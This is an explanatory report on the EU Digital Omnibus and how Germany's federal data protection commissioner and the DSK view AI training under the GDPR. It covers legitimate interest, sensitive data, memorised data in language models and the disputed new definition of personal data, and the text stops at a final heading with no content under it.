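# Germany's Federal Data Protection Commissioner on the EU Digital Omnibus and AI training

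## What is the Digital Omnibus, and who speaks for data protection in Germany?

The Digital Omnibus is a package of two draft EU laws that the European Commission presented on 19 November 2025. The data omnibus would amend several data laws, including the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has governed the use of personal data across the EU since 2018. The AI omnibus, which is already in force, amends the AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence.

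In Germany, the official response came from the Federal Commissioner for Data Protection and Freedom of Information (BfDI) and the Datenschutzkonferenz (DSK), the joint conference of the country's independent federal and state data protection authorities. The German abbreviation BfDI stands for both the commissioner and the office. Louisa Specht-Riemenschneider was commissioner when the package appeared and for ten months afterwards. The BfDI is one of the DSK's eighteen members, so a DSK resolution may go further than Specht-Riemenschneider would have gone alone, or less far.

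### What the GDPR regulates

The GDPR covers only personal data, which Article 4 defines as any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. This includes a name, as well as a forum post under a nickname if somebody could reasonably find out who wrote it. Truly anonymous data fall outside the law. Pseudonymised data are harder to classify. For example, a hospital may replace its patients' names with codes and keep the key somewhere else, but anyone who has the key can still identify the patients.

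Anyone who processes personal data needs one of the six legal bases in Article 6. The most familiar is consent. Two others apply when a company needs the data to perform a contract or obey a law, and two more cover emergencies and public tasks. Most of the argument about AI training concerns the sixth, legitimate interest, in Article 6(1)(f).

Courts and authorities test a legitimate interest in three steps. First, the company has to name an interest that is lawful and real. This is fairly easy, since the recitals of the GDPR give direct marketing as an example. Second, it has to show that it needs the data. It fails this step if it could reach the same end about as well with less personal data or none. Third, it weighs its interest against the interests and fundamental rights of the people concerned, and if theirs prevail, it must not use the data. What those people could reasonably expect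 to happen to their data matters here, and children's interests count for more. The company carries out the test itself before it starts and needs nobody's approval, but an authority or a court may review the result years later and disagree.

Article 9 forbids processing special categories of data, which include data on health, religion, political opinions and sexual orientation, unless a listed exception applies. This exception is needed in addition to a legal basis. The list includes explicit consent and data that people have manifestly made public about themselves, but not legitimate interest.

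Finally, people can demand that whoever holds their data tell them what it has, correct errors or, in many cases, erase the data. Where the holder relies on legitimate interest, people can also object for reasons related to their own situation, and the holder must then stop using the data unless it can show compelling reasons to continue.

A developer who scrapes the web for text to train a language model is subject to all of these rules at once. The text is full of personal data, including staff pages, obituaries and arguments in comment sections. The developer has no contact with the people in it and so cannot in practice get their consent, which usually leaves legitimate interest as the only legal basis. Relying on it means weighing the rights of millions of people whom the developer cannot name, many of whom wrote their posts long before anyone could have expected such a use. Some of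 the text concerns illnesses or sex lives, for which legitimate interest is not enough. In 2023, in a case between Meta and the German competition authority, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that if a company collects sensitive and other data in bulk and cannot separate them, one sensitive item brings the whole set under the ban on processing sensitive data, unless an exception applies.

Data subject rights are the hardest to apply to AI models. A company can delete a row from a database, but a trained model consists of numerical weights, and no single weight corresponds to a person. The model can still sometimes reproduce passages from its training text, and lawyers and engineers call any personal data in those passages memorised data. Removing one person's data from a trained model is difficult, and the surest method, retraining it without the text, is expensive.

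Specht-Riemenschneider described the mismatch in the interview that opens the BfDI's *34. Tätigkeitsbericht für den Datenschutz und die Informationsfreiheit* (2026), her activity report for 2025. She said that principles such as transparency and purpose limitation go back fifty years and presuppose a fundamentally different kind of data processing from AI's. Elsewhere in the report she calls on lawmakers to create specific legal bases for AI, because the existing ones often don't suit how the systems work. So she wanted legislation on this point as well, but she disagrees with the Commission about what it should contain.

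### The package of November 2025

The European Commission makes an economic case for the package, estimating in *Simpler digital rules to help EU businesses grow* (2025) that the measures could save businesses up to €5 billion in administrative costs by 2029. They are part of a wider programme to cut administrative burdens by at least 25%, and by 35% for small and medium-sized firms. In the same announcement, the Commission promises to simplify the GDPR "without lowering data protection standards". According to IAPP's *European Commission proposes significant reforms to GDPR, AI Act*, Commissioner Henna Virkkunen spoke at the launch of getting rid of "regulatory clutter", and Michael McGrath, the commissioner responsible for consumer protection and the rule of law, called the amendments balanced.

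Four changes in the data omnibus matter most for AI:

- A new Article 88c would state that companies may rely on legitimate interest to develop and operate AI.
- A new exception to Article 9 would cover sensitive data that remain in a training set or a model although the developer tried to keep them out.
- A new definition would make it depend on the particular holder's means of identification whether data are personal.
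- Companies could turn down requests for access, correction or erasure that amount to an abuse of the right.

The AI omnibus concerns a different law, the AI Act, and would mainly postpone that law's obligations for high-risk systems. The law firm Steptoe ranks this delay as the proposal's most significant change in its overview, *The European Commission published its proposed reform of the EU data protection*.

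The AI omnibus and the data omnibus are separate proposals, so Parliament and the member states could handle them at different speeds. The AI omnibus has been law since July 2026 (Cornelißen, *Daten-Omnibus*, 2026), but the data omnibus is still under negotiation. The member states agreed on their position in October (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026), and Parliament expects to have its own in February 2027. As of December 2026, none of the four GDPR changes applies yet.

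An omnibus is a single bill that changes many laws at once. Specht-Riemenschneider shared the aim of reducing bureaucracy but objected to the use of this form. She wrote in the BfDI report that the procedure in practice leaves parliaments and ministries less time, and that far-reaching changes first need an impact assessment and careful deliberation. She also found that the Commission had not adequately shown that some of its proposals would reduce bureaucracy at all. In her view, some of the supposed clarifications, including the new definition of personal data, change the substance of the law. This contradicts the promise that standards would stay the same, and whether she is right can only be judged provision by provision.

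### Who supervises whom

Germany divides data protection supervision between the federation and the states. The BfDI oversees many statutory health insurers and federal public bodies, including ministries, the federal police and the intelligence services. Among companies, it supervises only telecommunications and postal providers, according to Cornelißen (2026) in *Bund will Datenschutzaufsicht beim BfDI bündeln*. The authorities of the sixteen states supervise the rest of the private sector, as Dachwitz (2026) explains in *Bundesregierung will Länder beim Datenschutz entmachten*. For firms that operate across borders, the GDPR gives the lead to the authority of the country where they have their main EU establishment. For Google and Meta, that is the Irish Data Protection Commission.

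Article 6 does not allow public authorities to invoke legitimate interest for their official tasks. The bodies that the BfDI mainly supervises therefore have little use for the proposed Article 88c on AI training, and other authorities supervise most of the companies that would use it. Specht-Riemenschneider commented on the proposal chiefly as an adviser on legislation, and seldom as the authority that would enforce it.

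The federal government wants to change this. On 2 December 2026 the cabinet adopted a two-page outline, not yet a bill, that would move the supervision of business "as completely as possible" to the BfDI. The government has announced the reform for 2027 and believes it does not need the consent of the Bundesrat, the chamber of the state governments. Dachwitz reports that the state authorities call the plan legally untenable and costly. They had earlier estimated that the federal office would have to grow from 430 posts to about 900, whereas Specht-Riemenschneider, while in office, estimated that it would need between a high double-digit number and the low hundreds of extra posts. The state authorities recommend the Bundesrat's own reform proposals instead, according to LfDI Baden-Württemberg's *Landesdatenschutzaufsichten kritisieren Eckpunktepapier der Bundesregierung* (2026).

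For now the authorities coordinate through the DSK. It has eighteen members because Bavaria has two authorities, one for the public sector and one for companies. The chair changes every year, and Baden-Württemberg holds it in 2026. Working groups prepare the texts and the members vote on them, sometimes narrowly. In 2020 a critical assessment of Microsoft Office 365 passed by nine votes to eight. DSK resolutions have no legal force, even over the members who voted for them, but companies and politicians can learn from them how the authorities that enforce the GDPR in Germany interpret it or would like to see it changed.

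At EU level, the national authorities meet in the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), where each country has one vote. DATUREX's *§ 17 BDSG*, an unofficial translation of that section of Germany's Federal Data Protection Act, names the Federal Commissioner (BfDI) as the joint representative of all the German authorities, with the head of a state authority as deputy. Under the next section of the Act, the federal and state authorities have to agree on a common position beforehand. If they cannot, a simple majority can settle it, with one vote for the federation and one for each state. The commissioner is bound by the outcome in the EDPB even if her own office voted against it. An EDPB opinion may therefore differ from the BfDI's own view, since the German authorities first have to agree on a position and the other countries then have to accept it.

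The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) is a separate authority that oversees the EU's own institutions and also sits on the EDPB. The Commission must consult the EDPS when it proposes a law that affects data protection, and it may also consult the EDPB on especially important proposals. The two then work towards a joint opinion, as they did for the omnibus.

All of these opinions are advisory. Parliament and the Council, in which the member states' governments sit, decide on the omnibus and may disregard them. The authorities' binding powers lie in enforcement, where they can prohibit processing or impose fines. Still, lawmakers sometimes follow their advice. According to the BfDI, Parliament and the Council incorporated positions of the EDPB and the DSK into a recent regulation on procedure in cross-border GDPR cases. The final text contains binding deadlines for the authorities.

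### Specht-Riemenschneider and her successor

The Bundestag elected Specht-Riemenschneider, a law professor, on 16 May 2024 for a five-year term, according to *Bundestag wählt neuen Datenschutzbeauftragten* (Hausding, 2026). She aimed to advise early, while a law was being drafted or a product designed, and rejected the idea that data protection officials always slow things down. In 2025 her staff made 183 advisory and information visits, 22% more than the year before. In the EDPB she pushed for checklists and how-to papers for small firms.

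Her main project was ReguLab, a regulatory sandbox in which the authority spends several months working through the legal questions of a new technology with its developers. It started in early 2026 with projects from the health sector. Companies, federal bodies and research institutions can apply if their project raises a basic legal uncertainty. The BfDI prefers cases whose solutions others can reuse, and therefore publishes the results. She took a similar approach to memorised data. Between July and August 2025 her office asked the public seven questions about personal data in AI models, received 30 submissions from research, business and civil society, and held a round table with those involved.

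The commissioner was still firm with companies. In 2025 her office fined one telecommunications provider a total of €45 million. She also called for stricter rules on data brokers, who had traded her mobile number and the chancellor's. Part of her criticism of the omnibus was that it doesn't address the power imbalance between platforms and users, or whether people who click through consent requests really consent freely.

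Specht-Riemenschneider announced in the spring of 2026 that she would leave the office for health reasons, and Moritz Hennemann has been Federal Commissioner since the end of September. The conservative parliamentary group nominated Hennemann, who is also a law professor and whose research dealt largely with the value of data for innovation and the economy. *„Weder besonders hart, noch besonders lasch, sondern ausgewogen“* (Dachwitz, 2026) summarises his first press conference, where he promised supervision that would be neither especially hard nor especially lax. He expressly welcomed the debate on the omnibus and said that the GDPR had to become easier to understand and apply. He also hoped that the reform would remove the legal uncertainty around AI training, something Specht-Riemenschneider had also wanted.

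## What do the German authorities want the law to say about AI training?

The German authorities want new legal bases written for AI, which would set out what AI developers may and may not do with personal data. The Commission instead wants the GDPR to confirm that developers may use an existing legal basis, legitimate interest.

### The Commission's text

The draft Article 88c would let companies rely on legitimate interest when they need personal data to develop or operate an AI system or model. Taylor Wessing (2025) notes that this would not apply where another EU or national law explicitly requires consent. Developers would still have to pass the three-step test, so citing Article 88c would not be enough to justify scraping.

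As added safeguards, the draft requires the developer to keep personal data to a minimum when it selects sources and when it trains and tests the model. The developer also has to protect memorised data against disclosure, inform people more fully than usual and give them an unconditional right to object. At present, people have to justify an objection, and the company may be able to refuse it.

For sensitive data, the Commission proposes a new exception in Article 9(2)(k), with conditions in a new Article 9(5). The developer must first take measures to avoid collecting such data. If it still finds some in the training data or the model, it must remove them. If removal would take disproportionate effort, it may leave them in place but must keep them out of the model's outputs and away from third parties. The exception therefore covers sensitive data collected despite the developer's precautions.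 A company that deliberately collects health records to train a diagnostic model could hardly use it, and would need explicit consent or one of the existing exceptions, such as the one for research. The duty to remove sensitive data begins only when the developer identifies them, and the draft sets no standard for how thoroughly it has to search.

### What would this add to present law?

The German authorities want the law to say fairly little about legitimate interest. The EDPB (2024) accepted in Opinion 28/2024 that developers can in principle rely on legitimate interest to train AI models, provided they pass the three-step test. Five months later, a German court applied that test to one of the largest training projects in Europe.

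In April 2025, Meta announced that it would train its AI on adult users' public posts on Facebook and Instagram. The consumer association of North Rhine-Westphalia applied for an injunction, which Cologne's higher regional court (OLG Köln) refused on 23 May 2025. Because the proceedings were urgent, the judges examined the case only summarily, and Meta had to show only that its account was more likely true than not.

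The judges found Meta's interest specific enough because the company wanted to offer an assistant adapted to regional customs. The consumer association argued that Meta could use anonymised or synthetic data and had to show that it needed every item. The court saw no sufficiently reliable alternative and refused to set requirements that no developer could meet.

When weighing the interests, the court counted in Meta's favour that the posts were already public and could be found through search engines, that Meta removed some identifying details, and that users had about six weeks to object. It held that users had to expect AI training only for posts from 26 June 2024 onwards, when Meta had originally planned to start. For older posts, the right to object decided the matter in Meta's favour. That right does not help people who appear in someone else's posts, because only the account holder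 can object. The court admitted this, but considered the interference with their rights fairly minor, partly because a single mention tends to get lost in so much data.

The judgment is final, although the parties can still bring main proceedings, according to heise online's *Urgent decision*. Article 88c would turn the judgment's starting point into a rule for the whole EU. Even the article's consent exception might not have stopped Meta. The EU's Digital Markets Act forbids the largest platforms to combine personal data from different services without consent, but the Cologne judges held that Meta was not combining data in this sense because it did not link a user's Facebook posts to the same user's Instagram posts.

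The judges had more difficulty with Article 9's ban on processing sensitive data, which they were certain the training set would contain. An existing exception covers information that people have made public themselves, such as a user's public post about their own illness, but not a user's post about a friend's illness. The court nevertheless held that the ban takes effect only once the friend asks Meta to remove the data. It relied on a 2019 decision in which the EU's Court of Justice held that search engines have to check for sensitive data only on request.

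Removing a passage from a trained model, however, is much harder than removing a link from a search engine, and the Cologne judges conceded that later deletion is possible only to a limited extent. They were not entirely sure of their reading, as heise online's *Cologne ruling* also notes, and said that the main proceedings would have to consider a referral to the Court of Justice. The proposed exception in Article 9 would therefore change more than Article 88c would. It would give developers a written rule in place of a contestable analogy and require them to remove sensitive data they find without waiting for a request.

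### Specht-Riemenschneider's position

In the activity report, Specht-Riemenschneider expressly welcomes a clarification of the purposes and conditions for which AI training with personal data is allowed or banned in Europe. For example, she says the law should treat training for the common good differently from training for purely commercial purposes. According to heise online's *Data protection officer prepared for data use mandate and economic oversight*, she has also demanded that AI training that respects fundamental rights be possible in Europe, and named legal uncertainty as a decisive reason why companies shy away from AI.

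Article 88c does not distinguish between AI training for the common good and commercial training. A court can still consider a developer's purpose when it weighs the interests, but the purpose may have little effect. The OLG Köln acknowledged that Meta's AI serves mainly commercial ends, yet it ruled for Meta. For Specht-Riemenschneider's distinction to change such rulings, lawmakers would have to write it into the conditions for training. They would also have to define the common good, which she does not do in the report. That could be difficult because a company may sell the same language model to hospitals and advertisers.

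Her office also encountered the problem of legal bases in its supervisory work. The Federal Employment Agency wanted to use a large language model to help draft replies to general enquiries from the public. The BfDI examined the project at length, and one of the main issues was which legal basis allowed the agency to use data for training.

### The consultation on memorised data

The BfDI's consultation in the summer of 2025 dealt with the narrower question of how the law should treat personal data inside a finished model. Two of her officials, Bortnikov and Gosten (2026), presented the results in January 2026 in *Personenbezug in großen Sprachmodellen*. They start from the size of the training sets. Meta trained one version of its Llama 3 model on 15 trillion tokens, the fragments of words that such models process. Nobody can reliably remove all personal data from so much text, so when in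 doubt, one has to assume that some remains. Researchers have extracted such data from trained models.

Whether the GDPR applies to the model itself depends on whether the model is anonymous. Hamburg's data protection authority, the HmbBfDI (2024), argued that language models store no personal data, so merely storing a model is not processing. A few months later, the EDPB instead called on authorities to decide case by case. It wants them to accept a model as anonymous only if it is very unlikely that somebody could extract personal data of the people in the training set or that users could obtain such data through their queries, intentionally or not.

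The BfDI received thirty submissions, which were divided over whether language models are anonymous. In a sixth of them, respondents said that models always are, which the officials point out contradicts the EDPB's opinion. Another sixth said that models never are. Each group included a public body. The remaining two thirds wanted to judge each case by its risk. Respondents described the risk of extraction as real or high in 37% of the answers and as low in 27%. Because more than half of the submissions came from business, these figures should not be read as a poll, but they do show which arguments are in circulation.

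Among the respondents, D64 (2025), a digital policy association, demanded that a model count as processing of personal data unless its provider can show that nobody is identifiable. Bitkom (2025), the association of Germany's digital industry, saw a data protection issue mainly where somebody could extract personal data from a model by reasonable means. The internet industry association eco went further and compared using a trained model to using anonymised data, arguing that models usually no longer have access to the raw data and that their outputs contain no personal information. The research on extraction is evidence against the claim about outputs, at least as a general claim.

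Respondents agreed more on what to do when somebody demands erasure. About three quarters of the answers favoured measures around the model, such as filters that block certain outputs. Respondents considered this the only practical method at present, though some called it treating the symptoms. Only 4% thought that machine unlearning, which means techniques for removing particular information from a trained model, was ready for use. One respondent explained that even if a developer deleted every official picture of Mickey Mouse, the model would probably still contain information about him from all the copies and references.

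The consultation did not produce an agreed rule. In her report, Specht-Riemenschneider describes its findings as a basis for her further thinking on memorised data.

### The DSK resolution of December 2025

The German authorities jointly called for specific legal bases in a resolution of 12 December 2025, the Datenschutzkonferenz's *DSGVO-Reform* (2025). Specht-Riemenschneider made the same demand in her report of May 2026. Lower Saxony's authority had written a paper on AI and data subject rights, which Berlin's authority turned into a draft of the resolution. According to the minutes of the Datenschutzkonferenz (2025), sixteen members voted for it, none voted against, and one abstained.

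The DSK welcomes the Commission's initiative in principle and sees an urgent need to change the legal bases. It wants lawmakers to create new, specific legal bases for developing and operating AI, with safeguards for the people concerned, rather than improve Article 88c. It wants these to apply to companies and, as far as legislative powers allow, to public bodies. This would help authorities such as the Federal Employment Agency, because they cannot rely on legitimate interest for their official tasks and so would gain nothing from a rule based on it.

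The DSK names three situations that the new rules could cover:

- Developers scrape personal data from the web, including sensitive data, to build AI models.
- An organisation reuses data that it collected for another purpose, again including sensitive data, to build a specialised model for internal use. A hospital might train one on its old discharge letters, for example.
- Somebody operates a model that contains memorised data. This may be a company that bought the model and had no part in training it.

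For each of these, the DSK wants the law to set clear conditions and prohibitions. It does not say what it would prohibit. This is the largest gap in the resolution, because a list of permitted uses could be more generous or much stricter than the present balancing test, depending on what lawmakers include.

The DSK's proposals on what companies must tell people are more concrete. The GDPR does not explicitly require companies to tell people that an AI system is processing their data. The DSK would add this duty to Article 13, which covers data a company collects from people directly, and Article 14, which covers data it gets elsewhere. It would also change Article 15 so that anyone who asks a company what data it holds about them would learn if an AI system is processing it.

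The DSK is more cautious about correction, erasure, restriction of processing and objection. It accepts that a company may sometimes need disproportionate effort to honour these rights, for instance by retraining an entire language model. In such cases, it wants EU lawmakers to examine how to reduce the resulting risks or how to give people equally effective protection. The output filters from the BfDI's consultation are an obvious candidate, but it is doubtful that they are equivalent to erasure, because the data remain in the model and anyone who obtains the model can run it without the filter.

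In its March 2026 resolution for the Commission's wider review of EU digital law, *Stellungnahme zum Digital Fitness Check*, the Datenschutzkonferenz (DSK) again favours limited and targeted changes to the GDPR, with particular attention to people who need special protection.

### A scraped forum post

To compare the approaches, suppose a developer scrapes a public forum where a woman has written about her brother's depression and named him.

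Under present law the developer can claim a legitimate interest, but the Cologne ruling is of limited help. The judges remarked that web scraping would interfere with people's rights considerably more than Meta's plan, because Meta's safeguards would not work there. They also did not accept that people have to expect scraping just because it is common in the industry, though they thought this might have changed after ChatGPT was released in November 2022. The Datenschutzkonferenz, the joint body of the German data protection authorities, expressly excluded scraping from its June 2025 guidance on AI systems. Because the brother did not publish the information about his depression himself, the developer would also need other courts to share the Cologne view that the ban on sensitive data takes effect only on request. The brother is unlikely to make a request, since he does not know the data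 set exists.

Under the Commission's draft, the developer could rely on Article 88c for the post, if the balancing of interests comes out in its favour, and on the new exception in Article 9 for the diagnosis. It would have to try to filter out health data beforehand. If the developer later found the passage in its training set, it would have to delete the passage unless this took disproportionate effort. If the finished model had memorised the passage, reliably blocking it from the output might be enough. The brother could object without giving reasons, but only if he found out about the scraping. Once the model is trained, his objection would face the same technical obstacle as a request for erasure.

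The DSK wants the law itself to settle whether and how developers may scrape such a forum. Lawmakers might permit scraping in general and ban it for self-help forums, or require developers to respect a site's refusal. The DSK leaves these choices open, so its resolution does not show whether the developer could use the post. The developer would in principle have to tell the brother that an AI system is processing his data. But Article 14 already waives such notices where they would take disproportionate effort, and the DSK does not propose to change this. For people who appear in scraped data, the new duty might therefore require only a general notice on the developer's website.

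### Who disagrees with the DSK

Unlike the DSK, the EDPB and the EDPS think that legitimate interest is a sufficient legal basis for AI training if developers apply the test properly in each case. In their joint opinion of February 2026, they considered a special article on legitimate interest, Article 88c, unnecessary because the EDPB had already confirmed in 2024 that developers can rely on this basis. They were more open to an exception for sensitive data that end up in a training set unintentionally, but wanted a clearer scope and stronger safeguards. The DSK is also dissatisfied with Article 88c, but because it thinks the existing legal basis is insufficient, or at least does not provide enough legal certainty, and it wants more legislation than the Commission has proposed. Deleting Article 88c would therefore satisfy the European authorities but would not meet the DSK's main demand.

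The DSK's closest ally is the Federation of German Consumer Organisations (vzbv). On the same day as the DSK resolution, it published its own position, *Digitaler Omnibus* (2025), with a subtitle about missed aims and weakened rights. It also commissioned an expert opinion on the AI rules. vzbv's *KI-Rechtsgrundlage* contains a draft for a separate Article 6a on AI, with a new recital 30a to explain it. Article 6a would stand beside the GDPR's general legal bases, and lawmakers could give it its own conditions, whereas Article 88c would come near the end of the GDPR, in the chapter on special situations, and refer back to legitimate interest. Lawmakers would have to write a right to object into Article 6a, because Article 21 grants that right only where a company relies on legitimate interest or an organisation acts in the public interest.

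Industry mostly wants to keep legitimate interest. EAIF (2026), an industry group, treats Article 88c as a clarification of what the law already allows. Bitkom's argument about models also supports legitimate interest, since Bitkom wants legal duties to depend on the actual risk, and the balancing test lets a company take that risk into account. The test can also cover techniques that lawmakers have not thought of, whereas a list of permitted cases may soon be out of date. The Cologne ruling is good evidence that a large developer can pass the test. But Meta had its users' e-mail addresses and could offer them a working way to object before training began. A developer who scrapes the open web has neither, so the DSK's demand for a specific rule is strongest in that case.

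## Why do they object to the new definition of personal data?

If a developer's training data are not personal, the developer needs no legal basis and no exception for sensitive data, and the safeguards in the proposed Article 88c do not apply. The Commission's new definition of personal data in Article 4(1) could therefore affect some developers more than the rules written specifically for AI.

The new definition would mainly affect data sets in which codes have replaced names, such as medical records, customer histories and advertising profiles. It would make little difference to text scraped from the web, which is full of names that anyone can look up.

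### What would change in the law?

The draft adds to the present definition of personal data. Information about a person would not be personal data for a company or authority that cannot identify the person by means it is reasonably likely to use, even if somebody else can. It also would not become personal data for that company or authority merely because a potential later recipient could identify the person.

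The present law is less explicit than the draft. Recital 26 of the GDPR refers to all means reasonably likely to be used to identify someone, "either by the controller or by another person". The controller is whoever decides why and how to process the data. Lawyers have long disagreed about how much the other person's means count. On the absolute view, coded data are personal for everybody as long as anybody has the key. On the relative view, which the draft adopts, they are personal only for a holder who can identify the people concerned.

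A new Article 41a would also let the Commission set criteria for when pseudonymised data are no longer personal for certain recipients. The Commission would do this through an implementing act, which it adopts under the supervision of a committee of national representatives, without a vote in Parliament. A company that met the criteria could use this as evidence that it cannot identify anyone.

### What did the Court of Justice decide?

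The Commission relies mainly on *EDPS v SRB* (C-413/23 P), which the EU's Court of Justice decided on 4 September 2025. In 2017 the Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU agency for failing banks, arranged the sale of the Spanish bank Banco Popular and then asked its former shareholders and creditors to comment on whether they were owed compensation. The SRB replaced their names with codes and passed some of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte, which had no access to the key linking codes to names. Five people complained to the EDPS that the SRB's privacy notice had not mentioned Deloitte. The EDPS agreed, and the SRB challenged its decision in court. The case concerned the separate data protection regulation for EU institutions, which defines personal data as the GDPR does.

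The EDPS argued that pseudonymised data always remain personal because the key still exists. The Court rejected this, holding that pseudonymisation can, depending on the circumstances, prevent a recipient from identifying the people concerned, and that the data are then not personal for that recipient.

The EDPS nevertheless won on the duty to inform. The Court held that this duty arises when an organisation collects the data and must be judged from that organisation's position. The SRB knew who had written the comments, so it had to tell the writers about Deloitte, whether or not Deloitte could identify them.

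The Court also considered data that are passed to someone else. It drew on its 2023 judgment about vehicle identification numbers, which most people cannot link to an owner but someone with the registration papers can. If it cannot be ruled out that a recipient has reasonable means of identifying people, for instance by comparing the data with its own, those people count as identifiable both for the transfer and for the recipient's later use of the data.

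### A hospital and an AI developer

Suppose a hospital replaces the names in its discharge letters with codes, keeps the key and gives the letters to a company that wants to train its own diagnostic model.

The letters remain personal data for the hospital. It needs a legal basis for handing them over and, because they concern health, an exception under Article 9. It also has to tell the patients which recipients, or at least what kind of recipient, will get their data. After *EDPS v SRB*, it cannot leave the developer out just because the developer doesn't know who the patients are. Patients can still ask the hospital for access or erasure. The Commission's new definition would change none of this, since the hospital has the key.

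The developer first has to work out whether it could identify any patients, which may be possible even without the key. If a letter mentions a rare disease, the date of a road accident and the patient's village, anyone who can search the local newspaper may be able to identify the patient. If the developer could do this with reasonable effort, the letters are personal data for the developer too. It then needs its own legal basis and its own exception under Article 9, and in principle has to inform the patients. Otherwise, it has no obligations to the patients under the GDPR, and they can turn only to the hospital. Present law and the draft lead to the same result here.

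The Court's reasoning and the draft may differ once the developer passes the letters on. An insurer that buys them, for example, could match the dates and diagnoses with its own invoices. Under the Court's reasoning, the patients are then identifiable for the purposes of the sale, so the developer needs a legal basis and an Article 9 exception for it, even though it does not know who the patients are. Under the draft, the developer could argue that the letters do not become personal data for it merely because a later recipient can identify the patients. The GDPR would then not apply to the developer's side of the sale. The insurer would need a legal basis and an exception of its own, but by then it would already have the letters.

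The hospital can forbid resale in its contract with the developer, but it would have to notice a breach and enforce the contract itself. The patients would have no claim under the GDPR against the developer that sold their records.

### What the authorities say

In their joint opinion of 11 February 2026, the EDPB and the EDPS urge Parliament and the Council not to adopt the new definition. They argue that it goes beyond the Court's case law and would considerably narrow the concept of personal data. They also object to Article 41a because it would let the Commission decide by implementing act which pseudonymised data fall outside the GDPR.

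The German authorities contributed to the opinion as members of the EDPB, according to the DSK's press release of the same day, *Europäischer Datenschutzausschuss legt Stellungnahme zum Digitalen Omnibus vor* (2026). The two European bodies assessed whether each proposal would really simplify matters, create legal certainty or impair fundamental rights. They support many of the simplifications in principle.

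The press release also quotes Tobias Keber, Baden-Württemberg's commissioner and the DSK's chair for 2026. He welcomes better coordination between the EU's digital laws, but says that changing central definitions does not create legal certainty. He thinks an omnibus is meant for smaller adjustments, not changes with such far-reaching consequences. He is also more hesitant about AI than the DSK was in December 2025, when it passed a resolution demanding new legal bases. Keber accepts that AI rules would help legal certainty, but warns that they would considerably strain the GDPR's character as a law that treats all technologies alike.

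Specht-Riemenschneider's own objection is mainly about procedure. She regards the new definition as a substantive change that needs an impact assessment and more scrutiny than an omnibus allows. In this passage of the BfDI's activity report, she does not discuss *EDPS v SRB* or explain what the new wording would change, so her argument depends on someone else showing that the draft departs from existing law.

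In the interview that opens the report, she also says that lawmakers should focus on how people can regain control of their data online instead of quarrelling over definitions. Besides the imbalance of power and the doubts about consent, she names network effects and information overload as problems that she says the package does not address.

That criticism is too harsh about information overload. The data omnibus would require websites to let visitors refuse cookies with a single click and not to ask again for six months after a refusal. Browsers could also pass on a user's choice automatically. These rules would spare people many requests, but they would not help somebody who has to accept a platform's terms because all their friends use it. Specht-Riemenschneider favours services that manage consent on users' behalf. In a survey for her office, two thirds of respondents could well imagine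 using one.

The Commissioner says that data brokers unlawfully process data billions of times and that her office cannot get hold of them. Brokers often trade in advertising identifiers and location data without names, which a buyer may be able to link to a person. If the definition covered only data that the seller itself could link to a person, brokers would have another defence, and an authority would have to investigate a broker's technical means before it could apply the GDPR.

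### The case for the new definition

The committees of the Bundesrat, which represents the state governments, were divided. One passage in their recommendations of 16 March, *Empfehlungen der Ausschüsse* (2026), says that the proposal is right to move the definition towards the relative view. It cites paragraph 86 of *EDPS v SRB*, where the Court says that pseudonymisation may prevent others from identifying a person. The passage also credits the Commission with responding to the practical problem that technical progress makes it ever easier to re-identify people. Other passages warn of legal gaps, call for objective criteria and object that the change would take pseudonymised data out of the GDPR's protection.

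The full chamber sided with the sceptics on 27 March. According to heise online's *Digital Omnibus*, the chamber warned that whether data count as personal would depend more on the subjective circumstances of whoever processes them. If several companies share the processing, it might become completely unclear which of them the GDPR binds. The states feared long legal disputes and thought that some companies might even give up data-driven business models, although the new definition is supposed to help business.

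The Commission replied on 2 July in its *Stellungnahme der Europäischen Kommission zu dem Beschluss des Bundesrates* (2026) that the proposal does not change the concept of personal data and that the Commission has no intention of changing it. It wants to codify several of the Court's judgments, in particular *EDPS v SRB* and the older *Breyer*, and to have the member states apply the GDPR more uniformly. It defends Article 41a as a way to give companies technical guidance on pseudonymisation, which would help small firms most.

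In its reply, which is addressed to the Bundesrat and not to Specht-Riemenschneider, the Commission also responds to the demand for an impact assessment. It says its staff assessed the effects in a working document attached to the proposal. This is less than a full impact assessment, which normally compares several options and has to pass the Commission's own Regulatory Scrutiny Board. The Commission did examine the effects, but it chose the lighter form of examination for a change to the term on which the whole law depends.

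Business associations generally like the new definition. BVDW (2026), which represents Germany's digital industry and companies with data-driven business models, lists the clarification in Article 4 and the new Article 41a among the proposal's strengths. The definition appeals to businesses because many online advertisers work with identifiers and never learn a name, and companies that share coded data for research or AI training want to know that their partners do not take on every duty in the GDPR.

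### Does the draft follow the ruling?

The Commission's starting point is correct. The Court held that the same data can be personal for one organisation and not for another, and it rejected the EDPS's argument that coded data are always personal for everybody.

*Breyer* is also compatible with the draft if courts read the new text broadly. That 2016 case concerned German federal websites that stored visitors' IP addresses, which only the visitors' internet providers could link to a person. The Court held that the addresses could still be personal data for the website's operator if it had legal means of obtaining the missing information, for instance through the authorities after a cyberattack. A court could count this route among the operator's own means under the new definition. But the test that the draft writes into Article 4 leaves out the recital's reference to "another person", which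 would give companies a new argument for a narrower reading.

The sentence about later recipients is harder to reconcile with the case law, because the developer in the example could read it as covering the sale to the insurer. The Commission's defenders can reply that it mentions only a *potential* recipient. On their reading, data should not become personal because somebody might buy them next year, but the Court's rule would still apply once the developer has found its insurer. That would be a sensible rule, but the draft does not state it, and the developer's reading is just as plausible. If the Commission wanted only to codify the judgment, it could have included the Court's rule on transfers as well.

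On this point the EDPB and the EDPS have the better argument, and it supports Specht-Riemenschneider's view that the change is more than a clarification. But the dispute is narrower than either side suggests. The Court has already accepted the relative view, so striking the new definition would not restore the absolute view. Lawmakers could also keep most of the Commission's text and add that the GDPR applies to any transfer to somebody who can identify the people concerned.

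Legal certainty would remain a problem in either case. Under the relative view, each company has to judge what it could find out with reasonable effort, and the answer may change as re-identification gets easier. The hospital's letters might be anonymous for the developer this year and personal data next year, even if the text stays the same. The criteria under Article 41a could help, as could the guidelines on anonymisation and pseudonymisation that the EDPB is working on. In its final opinion, the Bundesrat (2026) goes further. It asks for a workable legal basis for anonymising data and wants the EDPB to draw up lists of suitable procedures, which the Commission could then make binding. The authorities would presumably find guidelines easier to accept, since these explain the scope of the GDPR without allowing the Commission to set it.

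### What the DSK would change instead

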